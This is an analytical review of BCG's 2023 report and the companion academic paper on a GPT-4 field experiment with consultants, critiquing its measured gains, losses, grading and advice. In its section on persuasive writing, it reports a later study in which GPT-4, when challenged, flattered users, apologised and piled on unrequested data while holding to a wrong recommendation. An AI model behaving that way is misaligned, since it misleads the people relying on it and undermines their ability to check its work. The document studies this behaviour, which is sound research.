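# BCG's 2023 report "How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI"

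## The report and the experiment behind it

*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (2023), by Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, is a report for business leaders on an experiment in which consultants worked with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model. The BCG Henderson Institute, the think tank of the management consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG), published it on 21 September 2023. All four authors worked for BCG. François Candelon was the institute's global director, Lisa Krayer and Saran Rajendran were project leaders, and David Zuluaga Martínez was a partner. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, is an academic account of the same experiment. It came out three days before the report as a working paper, a draft that researchers circulate before peer review. The peer-reviewed journal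 *Organization Science* published a revised version in March 2026, as Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute noted in *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

The BCG report mainly argues that generative AI creates value on the right tasks and destroys it on the wrong ones, and that people are bad at judging which is which. Participants with GPT-4 did 40% better than those without it at inventing and marketing a new product, but 23% worse at a business problem chosen so that the model would get it wrong. Candelon and colleagues call this a paradox because people seem to mistrust the technology where it could help most and trust it too much where it fails. They also warn that GPT-4 made participants' ideas more alike. They conclude that companies should treat adoption as a "change management effort" covering data, testing and staffing, and should revisit their decisions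 as the frontier moves, meaning the boundary between tasks that current AI does well and tasks that it does badly. They expect the size of the effects to differ in other settings.

### How the experiment ran

BCG's chief executive emailed the whole company to encourage people to take part, according to Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School in CXOTalk's online interview *Centaurs and Cyborgs* (2024). The call went to junior consultants who do client work but do not yet manage others. Of the 852 who enrolled, 758 finished, about 7% of BCG's consultants at that level. Each spent up to five hours on the experiment.

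1. Volunteers filled in a survey on their background, personality and attitude to new technology.
2. The organisers randomly assigned each person to one of two kinds of work, 385 to the product innovation task and 373 to the business case task. They balanced the groups by gender, location, time at BCG, openness to innovation and native English.
3. Everyone did a baseline task of the same kind without any AI. For the product innovation participants this was a plan for a new drink, in 30 minutes. The others had an hour to advise a clothing company on which sales channel to back.
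4. A further random draw put people into a control group, which would go on without GPT-4, an untrained group, which would get GPT-4 and nothing else, or a trained group, which would get GPT-4 after about 30 minutes of instruction.
5. Participants did the main task, with 90 minutes for product innovation and 60 for the business case. A closing survey and interviews followed.

The two accounts differ on whether participants were randomly assigned to the three groups before or after the baseline task. The order doesn't affect the comparison as long as baseline results didn't influence the assignment. A more serious limit is that all the participants volunteered, so they may not be typical of a whole workforce, even though random assignment makes the three groups comparable with one another.

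The experiment used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023. Participants reached it through a chat window that BCG's team had built and that stored every prompt and reply. Of the participants with access, 99% used it.

The training followed what Candelon and colleagues call a "tell, show, and do" format. Trainees heard about good practice, saw it applied to a sample task, and then tried GPT-4 on the baseline task they had just finished. Those assigned the business case also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning. The trainers cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such work, but the warning did not protect them from its errors.

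BCG gave participants incentives to do well. It noted participation in performance reviews, counted successful completion towards annual bonuses, and named the top 20% to their managers. Dell'Acqua and colleagues add that the top 5% received a small gift. These incentives make indifference a less likely explanation for why some participants copied GPT-4's answers. Still, the exercise was timed and concerned invented companies, so no real client would be affected by the advice.

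### The two tasks and their scores

The product innovation task consisted of 18 questions about inventing and launching a new shoe. For one question, participants had to give at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at a neglected market or sport. For others, they had to write a marketing slogan, focus group questions and a press release. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the questions covered the whole process from idea to launch. The experiment's designers chose this work because GPT-4 was good at it.

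In the business case task, participants advised the head of Kleding, a fictitious clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children, mainly on which brand to invest in to increase revenue. They had a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders, and wrote a note of 500 to 750 words. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews pointed to a different brand than the numbers alone did. When given the instructions and all the material, GPT-4 picked the wrong brand on its first attempt. Participants could still get the right answer by reading closely or by prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through.

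Dell'Acqua and colleagues adapted this case from those BCG uses in job interviews. It took them several rounds because they found it hard to design a task on which skilled people would consistently beat the AI. So the experiment can measure the harm from using GPT-4 on one case that it gets wrong, but it has no data on how often such cases turn up in a consultant's week.

Graders scored product innovation answers from 1 to 10. Candelon and colleagues describe the result as an average over creativity, persuasive writing, analytical thinking and overall writing skill. According to the more detailed account in the working paper, two people marked each answer, and the analysts averaged the two marks and then averaged across the questions a participant had answered. Graders marked a business case answer right if it named the correct brand and wrong otherwise.

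The graders were BCG consultants and business school students with grading experience. They did not know who had used GPT-4, and the analysis accounted for some graders being harsher than others. GPT-4 also graded everything separately. Candelon and colleagues report that its marks "largely coincided" with the human ones and led to the same conclusions. The two sets of marks agreed on the direction of the effects but less on their size. GPT-4 graded more leniently, giving the control group's product ideas an average of 7.2 where people gave 4.1, and the percentage gain from using GPT-4 was less than half as large on its marks as on the human ones.

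Candelon and colleagues used GPT-4's grades to compare the spread of performance before and after participants got GPT-4, because different human graders might have marked a participant's baseline and main answers. The claim that around 90% of participants improved probably also relies on GPT-4's grades. If so, it depends on GPT-4 grading text that it had largely written itself.

### Who did what, and who had an interest

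BCG ran the experiment and collected the data. Candelon and colleagues state in a footnote that BCG designed the study with input from six scholars, who then analysed the data. The six were Lakhani, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and Edward McFowland III of Harvard Business School, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf of the University of Warwick and Katherine Kellogg of the MIT Sloan School of Management. The working paper gives a similar account: the academics "advised" BCG on designing and running the experiment, and received the data afterwards.

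Lakhani's account in the CXOTalk interview makes the experiment sound more like a joint venture. Lakhani recalled that the idea arose when Candelon and colleagues came to Lakhani's office to talk about generative AI and knowledge workers. The original plan was purely quantitative. Then, in a trial run, a consultant who needed two hours for a task without the chatbot and 20 minutes with it compared the experience to junk food. That remark led the team to bring in Lifshitz-Assaf and Kellogg, who specialise in interviews, and the researchers interviewed more than 500 participants. BCG has continued to present the work as its own. *GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the follow-up as the second major field experiment "led by" the institute.

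BCG and the academics are also less separate than the footnote suggests. Everyone who wrote the BCG report except Zuluaga Martínez also co-wrote the working paper: Candelon, Krayer and Rajendran are three of its nine authors. Dell’Acqua and colleagues' 2026 journal version has the same nine authors and still lists those three under BCG. The academic paper is therefore only a partly independent check on the BCG report. Where the two accounts differ, it is probably because the three shared authors made different choices for different readers, not because two teams disagreed about the data.

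BCG had a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on adopting AI. On its website, promotion of the firm's AI work for clients directly follows the report by Candelon and colleagues. Candelon led AI projects for technology, media and telecommunications clients while directing the institute. Dell'Acqua and colleagues disclose that Lakhani advises BCG on AI strategy and that Harvard Business School paid for part of the research. Candelon and colleagues name Lakhani in the BCG report but don't mention the advisory role. Lakhani also told CXOTalk about working at BCG for a few years.

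These interests give more reason to doubt the report's advice than its measured effects. The team registered its main analyses in advance and assigned participants at random, and the graders did not know who had used GPT-4. BCG also published an unflattering result in which its own consultants did worse with the tool than without it. The recommendations had no such safeguards, and BCG sells change management, so it stands to benefit from a finding that AI is powerful, risky and in need of careful change management.

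### What the two accounts chose to tell

The text of the BCG report does not include "jagged frontier", the best-known phrase from the research. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the frontier "jagged" because two tasks can seem equally difficult when the AI can do only one of them, so a worker cannot infer from success on one task that the AI will manage the other. Candelon and colleagues kept the word "frontier" and the warning that a mismatch is hard to spot, but left out "jagged" and the idea behind it, which is the neatest explanation of why sensible people misjudge the tool.

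Candelon and colleagues promise companies "significant efficiency gains" but leave out the experiment's figures for speed and output, a more surprising omission in a document for executives. In the working paper, participants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the product innovation questions and worked 25.1% faster. Because participants had to stay on that task for the full 90 minutes, the researchers measured speed by the time people took to reach the last question. Candelon may have cared more about quality. When the CXOTalk host summed up the findings as being about productivity, Candelon objected that the word usually means doing things faster, and that the results were more about how good the work was.

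The BCG report also omits the quality scores from the business case, which affects how the result should be read. Graders marked each choice of brand right or wrong and scored the quality of each recommendation from 1 to 10. GPT-4 users scored higher on quality, including those who had picked the wrong brand. An executive who read only the BCG report would learn that GPT-4 made people wrong more often, but not that it also made their wrong answers look better to trained readers.

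The BCG report also leaves out the "centaurs" and "cyborgs", two styles that Dell'Acqua and colleagues observed among participants who used GPT-4 on the business case and still got it right. Centaurs divided the work, giving some parts to the AI and keeping others. Cyborgs mixed their own effort with the AI's throughout, for instance by starting a sentence and letting GPT-4 finish it. The omission left out little hard evidence, since the researchers were still studying how these styles affected performance when they wrote the working paper, but describing them would have shown managers what successful use looked like.

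Candelon and colleagues replaced this material with a programme for executives on data, workflows, staffing and experimentation. They also drew on the interviews, in which roughly 70% of a sample of participants worried that heavy use of GPT-4 might dull their creativity over time. They acknowledge that they have no data to confirm that worry.

### How the message reached business readers

The business press covered the report within a week but left out some of its qualifications. Tech Newsday's *BCG calls generative AI double-edged sword* (2023), published on 26 September, extended the result from a single business case to tasks that need critical thinking and problem-solving in general. *ChatGPT can boost or tank employee performance* (McGlauflin and Abrams, 2023), published the next day in *Fortune*'s newsletter for heads of human resources, reported the main figures accurately but said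 that trained participants did worse because they were overconfident in the chatbot. BCG had raised overconfidence only as a possible explanation, and was referring to people's confidence in their own skill with GPT-4.

On 6 October the four authors, Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, made their own case in a *Fortune* op-ed, *Why collaboration with generative AI is so tricky* (2023). Here they did write of a "jagged" frontier. They told executives that the most urgent step was to set up a "generative AI lab" in which every division tests the latest models on its own tasks. They also proposed a "complementor model", in which people should leave the AI's output nearly untouched where it is good and put their own effort into work that it cannot yet do. They contrasted this with the prevailing belief in close collaboration between people and AI, and maintained that the experiment suggests the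 opposite. But the organisers randomised access to GPT-4 and training, not the style of collaboration, and participants decided for themselves how closely to work with GPT-4.

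## What random assignment showed about where to use GPT-4

Three of the BCG report's claims come from comparing randomly assigned groups: that GPT-4 led to a 40% gain on product innovation, that it led to a 23% loss on the business case, and that training did not prevent the loss. Random assignment leaves little doubt that GPT-4 caused the gain and the loss, but their size is less certain because it depends on how graders marked the work and how the analysts converted marks into percentages.

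### The 40% gain on product innovation

The BCG report's 40% improvement is the rounded average of two gains in the 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which scored participants' work out of 10. The control group averaged 4.10. Participants who used GPT-4 scored 1.56 points higher (38%) without training and 1.75 points higher (42.5%) with it.

The gains shrank to 33.9% and 29.9%, or about 32% on average, in the 2026 journal version, which used three marks per answer instead of two. Participants with GPT-4 averaged almost the same in both versions, about 5.9 with training and 5.7 without. But the control group's average rose from 4.10 to 4.38, which accounts for nearly all of the drop. If Dell'Acqua and colleagues kept the original two marks and added a third, the gain on the third marks alone would be only about 18%.

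The journal version also includes ratings from five product or industrial design students, all with footwear experience. They rated about 3,850 shoe ideas one at a time, for creativity alone, and three of them also rated the answers to all 18 questions. The table compares these ratings with the others.

| Who graded, and what | Control group's average | Gain with training | Gain without training |
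|---|---|---|---|
| Two people per answer, all questions (2023) | 4.10 | 42.5% | 38% |
| Three people per answer, all questions (2026) | 4.38 | 33.9% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4, all questions (2026) | 7.10 | 19% | 17.1% |
| Design students, all questions (2026) | 4.50 | 38.9% | 35.9% |
| Design students, creativity of single ideas (2026) | 4.04 | 14% | 11.7% |

Every set of graders gave higher scores to the participants with GPT-4, so the direction of the effect is clear. The graders differed less than the percentages suggest. When GPT-4 did the grading, the gains were 1.35 and 1.22 points, close to the 1.48 and 1.31 points from human graders in the journal version. GPT-4's gains look much smaller as percentages because it graded more leniently. Because a 1-to-10 scale has no natural zero, a score that is 40% higher doesn't mean 40% more of anything a company could count.

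Comparing pairs of people avoids this problem and shows a very large effect. The test statistics in the journal version imply that a randomly chosen trained participant would outscore a randomly chosen member of the control group about 98% of the time, and an untrained participant would do so about 93% of the time.

The bottom row of the table matters most for anyone quoting the 40%. Marks for single ideas, the closest measure of creativity, rose by only 12% to 14%. A reader could easily think GPT-4 made people 40% more creative, because Candelon and colleagues call the task "creative product innovation". GPT-4 seems to have helped more with the rest of the work, such as explaining choices and writing memos and press releases. The gains barely changed when the analysts adjusted for spelling and grammar errors, so fewer such errors don't explain them. An executive who wants a single number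 would be safer saying that the work got marks about a third higher, without presenting that as a gain in creativity.

### The 23% loss on the business case

The business case has a simpler measure, the share of participants who named the right brand. In the control group 109 of 129 people did so, or 84.5%. In the untrained group it was 84 of 119, or 70.6%, and in the trained group 75 of 125, or 60%. Putting the two GPT-4 groups together gives 159 of 244, or 65.2%. The rest is arithmetic:

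- 84.5 − 65.2 = 19.3 percentage points
- 19.3 ÷ 84.5 = 0.23, or 23%

The "23%" in the BCG report and the "19 percentage points" in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' working paper describe the same result. Candelon and colleagues got 23% by dividing the 19-point drop in correct answers by the control group's success rate. The abstract of the 2026 journal version misreports the percentage-point drop as a percentage, stating that people using AI were "19% less likely" to be right. The result sounds even worse when measured by mistakes, because the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 15.5% to 34.8%.

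This result is the same in both versions of the paper, and it depends less on graders' taste. BCG consultants judged whether each answer was right, and GPT-4 agreed with them in more than 97% of cases. "Performed 23% worse" means that about 19 fewer people in every 100 picked the right brand, not that a typical participant's work was 23% poorer.

GPT-4 users also finished sooner. Participants could hand in the case early, and the control group took 38 minutes on average, compared with 31 for GPT-4 users without training and 26 for those with training. A manager looking only at turnaround time would have thought the tool was working well.

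### Training and the warning

Training raised product innovation scores slightly, by 0.18 points. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but the design students' marks for single ideas did not clearly differ between trained and untrained participants.

On the business case, the trained group did worse than the untrained group by 10.6 percentage points, or about 13 people in a group of 125. Candelon and colleagues describe this as "considerably worse" and puzzling, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that GPT-4 did harm. The gap's p-value was between 0.08 and 0.10, depending on which other factors the analysts adjusted for. This means that if training made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 8 to 10 times in 100 repeats of the experiment. Researchers usually want fewer than 5. The p-value for the gap between the control group and the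 untrained group was 0.002, and for the gap between the control group and the trained group it was even lower. It is safe to conclude that half an hour of training did not remove the harm, but whether it added to the harm is uncertain.

The summary at the front of the BCG report goes further, stating that even participants who had heard that GPT-4 might be wrong "did not challenge its output". The results contradict this. GPT-4's first answer to the case was wrong, yet 75 people in the trained group (60%) gave the right one. Most of them must have rejected GPT-4's answer, ignored it or prompted their way to a better one, so the summary's claim could be true of at most the other 40%. Later in the report, Candelon and colleagues are more careful, writing that "many" participants who used GPT-4 took its wrong output at face value.

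The experiment also didn't test the warning separately from the rest of the training, since no group received one without the other. The warning may have been too weak to matter, or half an hour of learning how useful GPT-4 could be may have cancelled its effect.

The comparison between groups cannot confirm Candelon and colleagues' conjecture that training made people overconfident in their own skill with GPT-4. The trained group finished about five minutes before the untrained group, a gap that is statistically clearer than the gap in accuracy. Overconfidence could explain the earlier finish, but greater trust in GPT-4 or having learned to work faster could explain it equally well. The working paper raises the possibility of greater trust for the product innovation task, where trained participants also copied more of GPT-4's text.

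### Why wrong answers were convincing

Candelon and colleagues think GPT-4's persuasive writing helped to mislead people. Their direct evidence is informal comments from many participants, who said they had found GPT-4's reasons very convincing. They also point out that GPT-4 gave its reasons after its recommendation, so even good reasons didn't show how it had reached that recommendation. In *Fortune*, they made the stronger claim that GPT-4 could justify almost any recommendation, including a wrong one.

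The quality marks, which the BCG report left out, provide firmer evidence, at least about how the writing affected readers. The graders judged clarity, coherence and persuasiveness, and did not know which brand was right. The control group averaged 5.9 out of 10, the untrained group 6.9 and the trained group 7.3. The trained group was wrong most often but wrote the most convincing memos. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this measure "recommendation quality" in the working paper and renamed it "subjective coherence quality" in the journal version. The new name is more accurate, since a memo could score well while recommending the wrong brand.

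Among people who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it, after adjustment for background and baseline work. This comparison is less reliable than the others because only 20 people in the control group got the case wrong, and random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison once the analysts sort people by their results. Still, a typical wrong memo written with GPT-4 seems to have read better than a typical right memo written without it. That should worry anyone who reviews such work, because a busy manager, much like the graders, has to judge an argument without a correct answer to check it against.

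None of this shows that GPT-4's arguments changed the participants' own minds. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute is too confident when its review of the study states that over-reliance on the AI, not ignorance of the task, was "the mechanism of failure". The control group's success shows that most consultants could solve the case. But the organisers did not randomise how much people relied on GPT-4, so over-reliance is the most likely explanation but not a measured cause.

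*GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025), a later study by Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues, looked for the process in the chat logs. Four of its six authors also worked on the paper about the original experiment. According to Walsh's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, they studied 72 BCG consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers while choosing a clothing brand for investment. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. The same number of people had GPT-4 for the business case, so the 72 were probably the ones among them who tried to check its work.

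The researchers found that GPT-4's replies became more insistent as people pushed back. At first the replies added statistics to support the original recommendation. When a consultant pressed further, GPT-4 apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of effort, but kept the same recommendation. Later replies used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. In one reply GPT-4 apologised for the confusion, then suggested that the user had not provided financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says the replies could overwhelm users with data and analysis they had not asked for.

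This is further evidence against the claim that participants did not challenge GPT-4, and it suggests that asking a chatbot to defend its answer is a poor way to check it. The study cannot show how many people would have found the right brand if the replies had been neutral, because every participant used the same version of GPT-4. Calling the replies "persuasion" is also an interpretation. A model that keeps elaborating on a mistaken analysis would produce much the same text even if it had no aim to persuade.

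Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that the study used a 2023 model and doubts that the case has a "correct" answer. Downes argues that a business student might reasonably defend a different choice against a professor. The model's age is a fair concern for anyone applying the finding today. The doubt about the answer is less damaging, because 85% of the people who worked without GPT-4 chose the same brand from the same documents. Their agreement suggests that the evidence in the case clearly favored that brand, though it doesn't prove that investing in it would pay off in a real company.

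### What one failing case can support

Candelon and colleagues concluded from the two tasks that companies should use generative AI for work inside the frontier and have people do the work beyond it without AI. In *Fortune*, they applied this rule to marketing, advising marketers to leave content creation to AI and concentrate on strategic decisions, such as which products to launch and how to position a brand. They wrote that AI "cannot yet do" this strategic work.

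In the experiment, GPT-4 helped on a product innovation task that included decisions about what to launch and whom to sell it to. Participants had to pick the best shoe idea and defend the choice, divide the footwear market into segments, and decide which segment mattered most. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found gains on each of the 18 questions, and also when they analyzed the analytical questions separately.

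Higher marks on the product innovation task do not prove that GPT-4 users made better decisions. The task had no right answers, so graders could judge only how good the work looked. On the business case, GPT-4 users also got higher marks for their writing, and the harm appeared only when graders checked the choice of brand against a known answer. GPT-4 may also have steered some people towards a worse shoe or a worse market on the product task, but graders had no answer to check against. Part of the contrast between the two tasks may therefore come from how the organisers measured success. Dell'Acqua and colleagues reply that consulting firms do judge writing by its quality and a strategy case by its answer, but they accept that subjective marks may be biased and call this a key limitation.

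The evidence for the other half of the rule is weaker. Candelon and colleagues describe business problem solving as "a capability outside this frontier", but they tested only one case, which was designed for GPT-4 to fail. In *Fortune* they put the case "clearly" beyond GPT-4's frontier, but the working paper they co-authored puts it "just outside". The second description fits better, since participants could reach the right answer by prompting GPT-4 to think harder. And if the frontier is jagged, one failure is weak evidence about a category as broad as business problem solving.

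Candelon and colleagues argue that language models are better at generating ideas than at weighing subtle interviews against numbers. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite, offers some outside support. It pooled many experiments and found that AI tends to help people more with creating content than with making decisions. But the BCG experiment doesn't show which feature of the case caused the trouble. It could have been the clues buried in the interviews, the misleadingly complete spreadsheet or the demand for a single choice.

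In the journal version, Dell'Acqua and colleagues concede that including only one task beyond the AI's abilities is "an inherent limitation". They argue that even one such task can do serious damage when people rely too much on the AI's output. This is a good answer to the narrower question of whether harm can happen. One well-designed case is enough to show that it can, and this one is more convincing because the participants were skilled, had a stake in doing well and were doing a familiar kind of work.

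Deciding where to use GPT-4 also requires knowing how often such cases come up, which the experiment did not measure. Assuming the 19-point loss applied to every task like the business case, using GPT-4 for everything would add about one wrong answer per 100 assignments if one in 20 were such a task, and nearly ten if half were. A company might accept one more wrong answer per 100 in exchange for faster and better work elsewhere, but few would accept nearly ten.

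A manager also has to recognise the risky assignments in advance. BCG could do this because its staff knew the answer and had tried the case on GPT-4 beforehand. Where that isn't possible, consultants might do best to settle on an answer themselves and use GPT-4 only for the writing, since it made the business case memos more readable even as it led people to the wrong brand. The BCG report does not consider this approach, which remains untested because the organisers did not assign anyone to work in that order.

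## What the participants' texts showed about editing, skill and idea diversity

Candelon and colleagues reported that people who edited GPT-4's product innovation answers made them worse. That conclusion rests on participants' own choices, because the organisers decided who got GPT-4 but not what participants asked it or how much of its text they kept. Candelon and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 brought weaker consultants almost level with stronger ones and made the group's ideas 41% less diverse. The loss of diversity does come from comparing randomly assigned groups, but its size depends heavily on how one measures the difference between ideas.

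Two appendices to the 2023 working paper give the details on editing and diversity. The 2026 journal version by Dell'Acqua and colleagues and its online appendix omit both analyses, so neither claim is backed by a peer-reviewed account of this experiment. The omission isn't a retraction, since the team may have run out of space or saved the material for another paper.

### Editing and the "final draft" advice

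On the product innovation task, answers that differed more from GPT-4's draft tended to rank lower for quality. Candelon and colleagues reported a drop of about 17 percentile points for every 10% of extra divergence, and concluded that human efforts to enhance GPT-4's text "decrease quality". For tasks that AI has mastered, they advised companies to treat its output as a "plausible final draft" and have staff check it against the firm's guardrails but otherwise mostly leave it alone.

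The working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues explains how the team measured copying. For each answer, they found the most similar reply in the participant's whole chat with GPT-4. They then counted the fewest single-character changes that would turn one text into the other, where a change means inserting, deleting or replacing a character, or swapping two neighbouring ones. They called the resulting score retainment:

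retainment = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer text)

A retainment score of 1 means an exact copy, and 0 means that every character differs. Suppose GPT-4 had replied "Shoes for night nurses", which is 22 characters long. A participant who submitted "Shoes for nurses" would have deleted six characters and scored 1 − 6/22, or 0.73. One who submitted "Shoes for night guards" would have changed only four characters and scored 0.82, despite switching to a different customer, because retainment doesn't measure meaning. It can also understate copying, because someone who combined parts of several replies would get a low score without writing any of the text.

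The link between copying and quality doesn't show that editing made answers worse. A participant might have spent ten minutes getting GPT-4 to improve an answer and then pasted in the result, which would count as almost pure copying. Dell'Acqua and colleagues raise this possibility and concede that their analysis cannot distinguish careful prompting from handing over judgement to the AI. They call the idea that less human intervention gives better results a "cursory interpretation" that may be right but needs more study. Three of the BCG report's four authors co-wrote that warning, yet the report makes the causal claim without it.

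Participants may also have edited more when GPT-4 gave them a poor reply. Their edited answers might still have scored below those that started from a good reply, so editing would be correlated with low scores even if it improved every answer. The organisers could have ruled this out by giving participants the same drafts and randomly assigning some to edit them and others to leave them unchanged.

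In the working paper's appendix, a straight line fitted to participants' average scores starts at 7.55 points for someone who kept none of GPT-4's text and rises by 1.21 points, to 8.76, for someone who kept all of it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues don't say who gave these scores, but it was almost certainly GPT-4. A standard fitted line passes through the average of the data, so the average score must lie between 7.55 and 8.76. Human graders gave GPT-4 users about 5.7 on average, while GPT-4 gave them about 8.5. The result may therefore partly mean that GPT-4 gave higher scores to text closer to its own. The 17 percentile points may or may not rest on the same scores, because Candelon and colleagues relied mainly on human grades but don't name the grader for this result.

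Percentiles also make a small difference look large. On the working paper's line, keeping a tenth less of GPT-4's text is associated with a score only 0.12 points lower on a 10-point scale. If most scores are close together, even that gap can change someone's rank a lot. The rate of 17 percentile points for each tenth cannot hold for heavy editing, because six such drops would total 102 percentile points.

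The retainment scores are also evidence against half of the BCG report's paradox, the claim that people mistrust AI where it could help them most. The most common average retainment was about 0.87, which a participant could reach by changing a few words per answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe this as "copying and pasting". This looks much more like ready acceptance than mistrust. Candelon and colleagues give no direct measure of trust, so they seem to have inferred mistrust from some people's editing. Some of those people may have distrusted GPT-4, but others may have been fixing a mistake or adding something they knew.

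More recent research supports part of the "final draft" advice by showing that GPT-4's unedited output can compete with people's work. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 ideas from GPT-4 with 200 that MBA students came up with in 2021, before chatbots were widely used. All were for products that college students might buy for $50 or less. College-age Americans rated how likely they were to buy each product, from 0% to 100%. The students' ideas averaged 40%. GPT-4's averaged 46% when it had the same instructions as the students, and 49% when the researchers also showed it six successful ideas from earlier classes.

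The researchers also had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style. This made no clear difference to the ratings, so smoother writing probably doesn't explain GPT-4's lead. But the study didn't test whether a person could have improved GPT-4's ideas, which the BCG advice depends on. The study is also not fully independent of the BCG experiment, since Ethan Mollick co-wrote both it and the working paper.

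More cautious advice would be to ask the AI for a better draft before rewriting by hand, and to leave the text alone only after someone has checked the substance. A consultant who had accepted GPT-4's first answer to the business case as final would have recommended the wrong brand.

### Whether GPT-4 levelled skill

On the product innovation task, GPT-4 users whose baseline work ranked in the bottom half improved by 43%, and those in the top half by 17%. Candelon and colleagues called generative AI "a great leveler of proficiency on certain tasks" and wrote that weaker participants ended up nearly matching stronger ones. They suggested the effect might be larger in workforces with a wider range of skill.

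The analysts calculated these percentages by comparing each half's score on the shoe task with its earlier score on the drink task, so both the tool and the task had changed. They left the control group out of the comparison. The 40% gain, by contrast, came from comparing people with and without GPT-4.

That makes the result vulnerable to regression to the mean. A baseline score reflects skill and luck, such as whether a good idea came in time or the grader was generous. On average, people in the bottom half will have had more bad luck than good, and there is no reason for it to repeat. Their scores would tend to rise on a second task even without help, while the top half's would tend to fall. Reporting gains as percentages widens the gap further, because the same gain is a bigger share of a lower starting score.

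Suppose, for example, that all the consultants were equally skilled, and luck alone gave half of them a score of 3.5 on the baseline task and the other half 4.5. If they all scored 5.5 with GPT-4, the "weaker" half would improve by 57% and the "stronger" half by 22%, even though GPT-4 helped everyone equally.

Luck may have mattered a lot in the real scores too. In the working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, participants who scored one point higher on the drink task scored only about 0.16 points higher on the shoe task, after adjustment for their group and background. Levelling could also explain some of this weak link, since two-thirds of the participants had GPT-4 for the second task. A fair test would measure the gap between GPT-4 users and control participants in the bottom half, and compare it with the same gap in the top half. Neither version of the academic paper reports this comparison.

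Candelon and colleagues also wrote that GPT-4 "dramatically reduced" the variance in performance, based on the marks GPT-4 gave to participants' answers in the baseline and main tasks. Some of that reduction may have occurred because the baseline task had five questions and the main task had 18, and luck evens out more over a larger number of answers.

The control group offers a better comparison, and it shows no sign that GPT-4 narrowed the spread of scores. In the journal version by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, the standard deviation of the marks from human graders (roughly, the typical distance from the group's average) was 0.45 in the control group, 0.52 in the trained group and 0.61 in the untrained group. Scores therefore varied slightly more among people who had GPT-4. GPT-4 may still have made earlier skill matter less while creating new differences in how well people used it.

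The journal version no longer gives the 43% and 17% figures, though it still suggests that generative AI may be a "significant equalizer" in high-end knowledge work. The other studies that Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite had mixed results. In customer support, AI mainly helped less skilled workers. In law school exams, it helped the weakest students enormously, while the strongest did worse. Among small-scale entrepreneurs in Kenya, high performers benefited from AI advice and low performers tended to fare worse. AI could plausibly narrow performance gaps somewhat on tasks it does well, but the Kenyan result is a reason to doubt that the gaps would automatically narrow more in a workforce more varied in skill.

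### What the 41% loss of diversity measures

The working paper's diversity analysis covers only the first product innovation question, which asked for at least ten ideas for a new shoe. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured how alike the ideas were in three steps:

1. They split each participant's answer into separate ideas.
2. They used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns a piece of text into 512 numbers representing its meaning. Two ideas that mean much the same get similar numbers even if they share no words.
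3. They compared each idea with all the ideas from other people in the same group, and averaged the similarity scores for each participant.

A higher average means less diversity. They also put the question to ChatGPT in 100 separate sessions with no person involved. Those answers were the most alike, the control group's were the least alike, and those of participants with GPT-4 fell in between. So people seem to have added some variety to GPT-4's output. Candelon and colleagues, however, report that participants' edits to GPT-4's text did little to widen the range of ideas. If that is right, most of the extra variety probably came from different prompts.

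In the text of the BCG report, Candelon and colleagues state that diversity was 41% lower among GPT-4 users than in the control group. That figure doesn't appear in the working paper, and they don't give the two averages or the formula that turned similarity into diversity. The choice of formula can greatly change the percentage. Terwiesch and colleagues, who define diversity as one minus average similarity, scored the students' product ideas at 0.773 and GPT-4's at 0.585. This difference could be described as a 24% loss of diversity or an 83% rise in similarity.

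Without the formula behind the 41% figure, nobody can compare it with results from other studies. The BCG report's summary also overgeneralizes by calling it a loss in a group's "diversity of thought", when the published method covers a single list of shoe ideas. The direction of the effect is better supported, because participants were randomly assigned to groups and the measure is based on meaning.

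Less varied ideas don't necessarily lead to worse products. Graders gave the GPT-4 users' lists higher marks for creativity, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that each person's best ideas may not follow the same pattern as the whole list. A company launching one shoe needs only one excellent idea, and the appendix doesn't show whether GPT-4 made such an idea more or less likely.

To protect diversity, Candelon and colleagues advise leaders to have people generate ideas both with and without AI. They cite an overlap, or "semantic similarity", of less than 10% between the control group's ideas and the GPT-4 users' ideas. Again, the text doesn't explain the calculation. The figure is probably not the average similarity described above, because everyone was answering the same question about shoes, which would likely push the average above 10%. Even the students' ideas in the later study,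 which ranged from laptop stands to water bottle straps, had an average similarity of about 0.23.

The low overlap also needs a baseline, such as the overlap between two random halves of the control group. If people working alone rarely think of the same shoe, any two groups will overlap very little, whether or not one of them used GPT-4. Ideas can also be different without being good. The advice is still sensible, because a second source of ideas costs a company little and will probably produce some that the first one missed. But the 10% figure doesn't show how much a company would gain from following it.

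### Later research on restoring variety

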